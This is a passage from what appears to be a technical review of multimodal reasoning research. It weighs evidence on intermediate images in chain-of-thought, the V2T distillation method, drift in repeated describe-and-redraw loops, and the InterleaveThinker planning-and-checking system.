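| Counting, 7 | 60% | 66% | 58% |
| Connect Four, 3 | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Connect Four, 5 | 12% | 12% | 10% |
| Connect Four, 7 | 14% | 16% | 10% |

Images helped on both tasks after three steps and hurt slightly after seven. Between those points, accuracy with images fell only from 64% to 60% in counting and rose from 8% to 14% in Connect Four. Accuracy without images changed more, rising by 10 points in counting and 12 in Connect Four. By the seventh step, the written solution already contains most of what the images show, so the images add little. This explains the reversal at least as well as growing interference does.

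The differences are also small. Every percentage in the table is even, which suggests 50 problems per condition. The 6-point advantage of removing seven images from the counting problems would then come from three problems. The grey area lowered accuracy in all six rows, which is more consistent evidence that irrelevant visual material does harm. The large gaps in loss probably reflect differences in wording or format more than damage to the reasoning. For example, a model with little training on chains of text and images might predict different words after a picture. This explanation is harder to judge because the paper doesn't name the model used for these measurements.

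### Learning from images and answering in text

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model should learn from intermediate images but answer without them. Their method, V2T, resembles Visual-OPSD, the distillation method tested on ThinkMorph, except that the V2T student learns from the dataset's correct solutions rather than from solutions it wrote itself.

The researchers first fine-tune a teacher, based on Qwen2.5-VL, on about 23,000 chains of text and correct images. The student is another copy of Qwen2.5-VL that receives only the original picture. At each point in the correct written solution, its training reduces

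loss = text loss + 0.1 · KL(teacher ‖ student) + 0.5 · attention loss

The first term rewards the student for predicting the correct text. The second moves the student's probabilities toward those of the teacher, which also receives the intermediate images. When an intermediate image corresponds to a region of the original, as a crop does, the third term trains the student to attend to that region as the teacher attends to the intermediate image.

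On 800 new Zebra-CoT problems, the student averaged 75.5%, compared with 61.2% for the teacher and 57.6% for the untrained model. The 14.3-point gain over the teacher overstates the improvement, because the teacher had learned to expect intermediate images but had to answer without them. The researchers also ran their main image-drawing competitor, a model based on BAGEL, in text only, so their results don't establish that V2T beats a model that actually draws.

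The scores on ten other visual tests allow a more useful comparison, since they include a version trained on written solutions alone.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL | Average of ten tests | VSTAR (small objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8% | 75.9% |
| Trained on text only | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| Teacher, trained with images | 54.9% | 62.8% |
| V2T without the attention term | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| V2T | 61.8% | 80.1% |
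| V2T with reinforcement learning | 63.4% | 82.2% |

Adding the teacher's probabilities to the text training raised the student's score by only 0.9 points, leaving it below the untrained model's. The attention term, which teaches the model where to look in the original photograph, added another 4.7 points, so it accounted for most of the benefit on these tests. Knowing where to look helps the model find a small object, but no region of the original shows a sheet of paper after it is unfolded or a car after it has moved.

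The gain also depended on the settings. The researchers tried four combinations of weights for the last two terms. The one they chose averaged 61.8%, and the other three averaged between 56.2% and 56.7%, all below the untrained model. They appear to have chosen the weights using the same average they report, and they trained each version only once, so the result may be partly luck.

V2T avoids drawing errors because the student never draws. It can still make mistakes in its text, and it made about as many basic perception errors as the text-only version (364 against 366). It improved more on spatial relations and scene layout, where errors fell from 241 to 193.

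### Drift when models describe and redraw images

A series of generated images can also drift from the original subject without any step being obviously wrong. Several groups have studied this with a version of the game of telephone, in which one model describes a picture, a generator draws a new picture from the description, and the cycle repeats.

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) reported the largest of these experiments in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. They used Stable Diffusion XL to draw and LLaVA to describe each picture in at most 50 words. They ran 700 loops of 100 rounds each, one for each combination of 100 varied starting sentences and seven levels of randomness in the wording.

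One loop began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. The pictures went from a man who looked like a politician to people reading in a library, and then to a luxurious room with no trace of politics. Other loops also ended in stock images such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. The researchers called these images "visual elevator music" and sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups.

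Some of this convergence comes from the setup. A fifty-word description leaves out most of a picture, and the prompt's instruction to describe each one in "vivid, artistic terms" would favour dramatic lighting and grand buildings. The number 12 is also less informative than it seems, because a clustering program will divide any collection into groups. When the seven levels of randomness were analysed separately, each produced between 14 and 20 groups.

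In a second experiment, Hintze and colleagues paired four image generators with four describing models. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed from round to round, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%. Most of the variation came from neither choice, but the result suggests that improving the generator alone would do little to stop this drift, because the generator never receives details that the description leaves out.

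Errors can grow through mistakes in describing images or in generating them. In *Saying the Unsaid* (2025), a model reads a cow as a pig, and a generator draws a balloon instead of a cherry. The paper attributes such swaps to associations inside the models and uses repeated rounds of description and generation to amplify weak associations until they become visible.

Drift can also happen without any mistake. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) describes a loop that began with the prompt "a happy day". The generator drew a wedding photo shoot, and over several rounds the pictures changed to an ordinary walk in a garden. Each picture was still a fair illustration of a happy day. The prompt had left almost everything open, so the generator filled in the details, and each new description turned some of them into requirements for the next picture. Loops that began with an image stayed much closer to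 where they started, even after 20 rounds, because the first description was already detailed.

A judge that compares each picture only with the one before it can easily miss drift. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that from the second round onward, successive images in such a loop generally scored above 0.75 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, and interprets this as rapid convergence. But small steps can add up to a large change, as they did in the loops that Hintze and colleagues ran. After about 20 rounds, each description differed from the previous one by only 0.13 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 means the same meaning and 1 means unrelated, but the distance from the starting sentence had reached about 0.85.

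*Are Any-to-Any Models More Consistent Across Modality Transfers Than Specialists?* (Chung, Yoon and colleagues) compared unified models, which read and draw with the same network, with arbitrary pairs of specialised models on 1,000 images, and found that the unified models did not consistently drift less. Unified models can also differ widely from one another. *The Telephone Game* (Mollah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) put seven of them through repeated cycles and measured both the overall change in meaning and whether the requested objects were still present. BAGEL preserved the meaning over many cycles, while VILA-U lost it quickly despite scoring well on single-step tests. A good single-step score is therefore weak evidence that a model can maintain a scene over several images.

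Telephone loops are a harsher test than most visual reasoning because only the latest description carries over from earlier rounds. In a chain of thought, the original photograph, the question and the earlier images usually remain in the context, so the model could in principle refer back to them.

Repeatedly editing an image is closer to what happens in a chain of thought, and it also causes drift. *Agent Banana* (2026) reports that areas meant to stay unchanged gradually take on the textures and style the generator tends to produce, because it redraws them with every edit. Each version can look realistic, and a standard measure of background preservation can even improve as the image drifts further from the original. Accuracy scores may not reveal the problem either. When Yu and colleagues applied ten edits in a row, accuracy changed little after the first.

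### Planning first and checking each image

*InterleaveThinker* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to stop errors from accumulating in sequences of images, such as a guide to drawing a cat. The paper identifies two problems with unified models that produce such sequences one step at a time. Small defects in early images grow in later ones, and the latest image can lead the model away from its task. For example, a model illustrating repeated push-ups may stop halfway because the current picture already resembles the final position.

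Their system divides the work among three models:

1. A planner writes the instructions for every step before the generator draws anything.
2. An image generator carries out the first instruction, and then edits its latest accepted image to carry out each later one.
3. A critic compares the image before the step with the image after it, and decides whether the change matches the instruction. If it doesn't, the critic rewrites the prompt and the generator tries again, up to a total of five attempts.

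The planner and critic are fine-tuned from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, while the generator needs no further training. Reinforcement learning then rewards the critic for correct verdicts and for new prompts that lead to better images, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rewards apply to one step at a time because a full sequence can take more than 25 calls to the generator.

With FLUX.2-klein as the generator, the system averaged 66.3 out of 100 on UEval, which scores answers that combine text and pictures. Google's Nano Banana scored about the same (66.0). The next table shows how the system's score changed with the number of attempts and the division of work.

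| Version | Text | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per image | 58.5 | 61.8 | 60.2 |
| Up to three attempts | 58.6 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
| Up to five attempts | 58.6 | 74.0 | 66.3 |
| One model plans and checks | 45.2 | 63.7 | 54.5 |

Checking and redrawing improved the images. The first two extra attempts added 10.2 points to the image score, and the next two added only 2.0. We would expect these diminishing returns if the remaining faults are mostly ones that the critic overlooks or the generator can't fix. Replacing both the planner and the critic with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the average to 77.4, so the small models were limiting the system more than the generator was.

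Zheng and colleagues take the combined model's low score as evidence that looking at intermediate images distracts a planner. But this setup also made one small model learn two tasks, and its text score fell by 13 points. A fairer test would keep two separate models and let the planner revise its instructions after each image.

The system also raised FLUX.2-klein's score from 0.47 to 0.73 on WISE, a test of generating images from prompts that require knowledge, and from 13.3 to 28.9 on RISE, a test of image edits that require reasoning. Much of these gains could come from the planner supplying facts the generator lacks, as happened when researchers rewrote the KnowVis prompts.

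None of these tests requires a model to answer a question using the pictures it has drawn, and planning everything in advance may not suit such a task. A planner can list the steps for drawing a cat in advance because they don't depend on how the first sketch turns out. But in Rush Hour, the complete list of moves is the answer, so a planner that could write it wouldn't need the pictures. A model that draws because it doesn't yet know the next move has to look at each image before it continues, and InterleaveThinker removes this feedback.

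The critic also compares each new image only with the one before it, so it could approve a series of small changes that together alter the scene. *ConserveEdit* (2026) examines this problem with a simulated editor that sometimes shifts the whole frame by a pixel or two or slightly changes the colour of a face. When the system had no mask marking the area to edit and checked each edit against the current image, the drift grew with the number of edits. Checking against the original image limited the drift, but the system accepted fewer edits.
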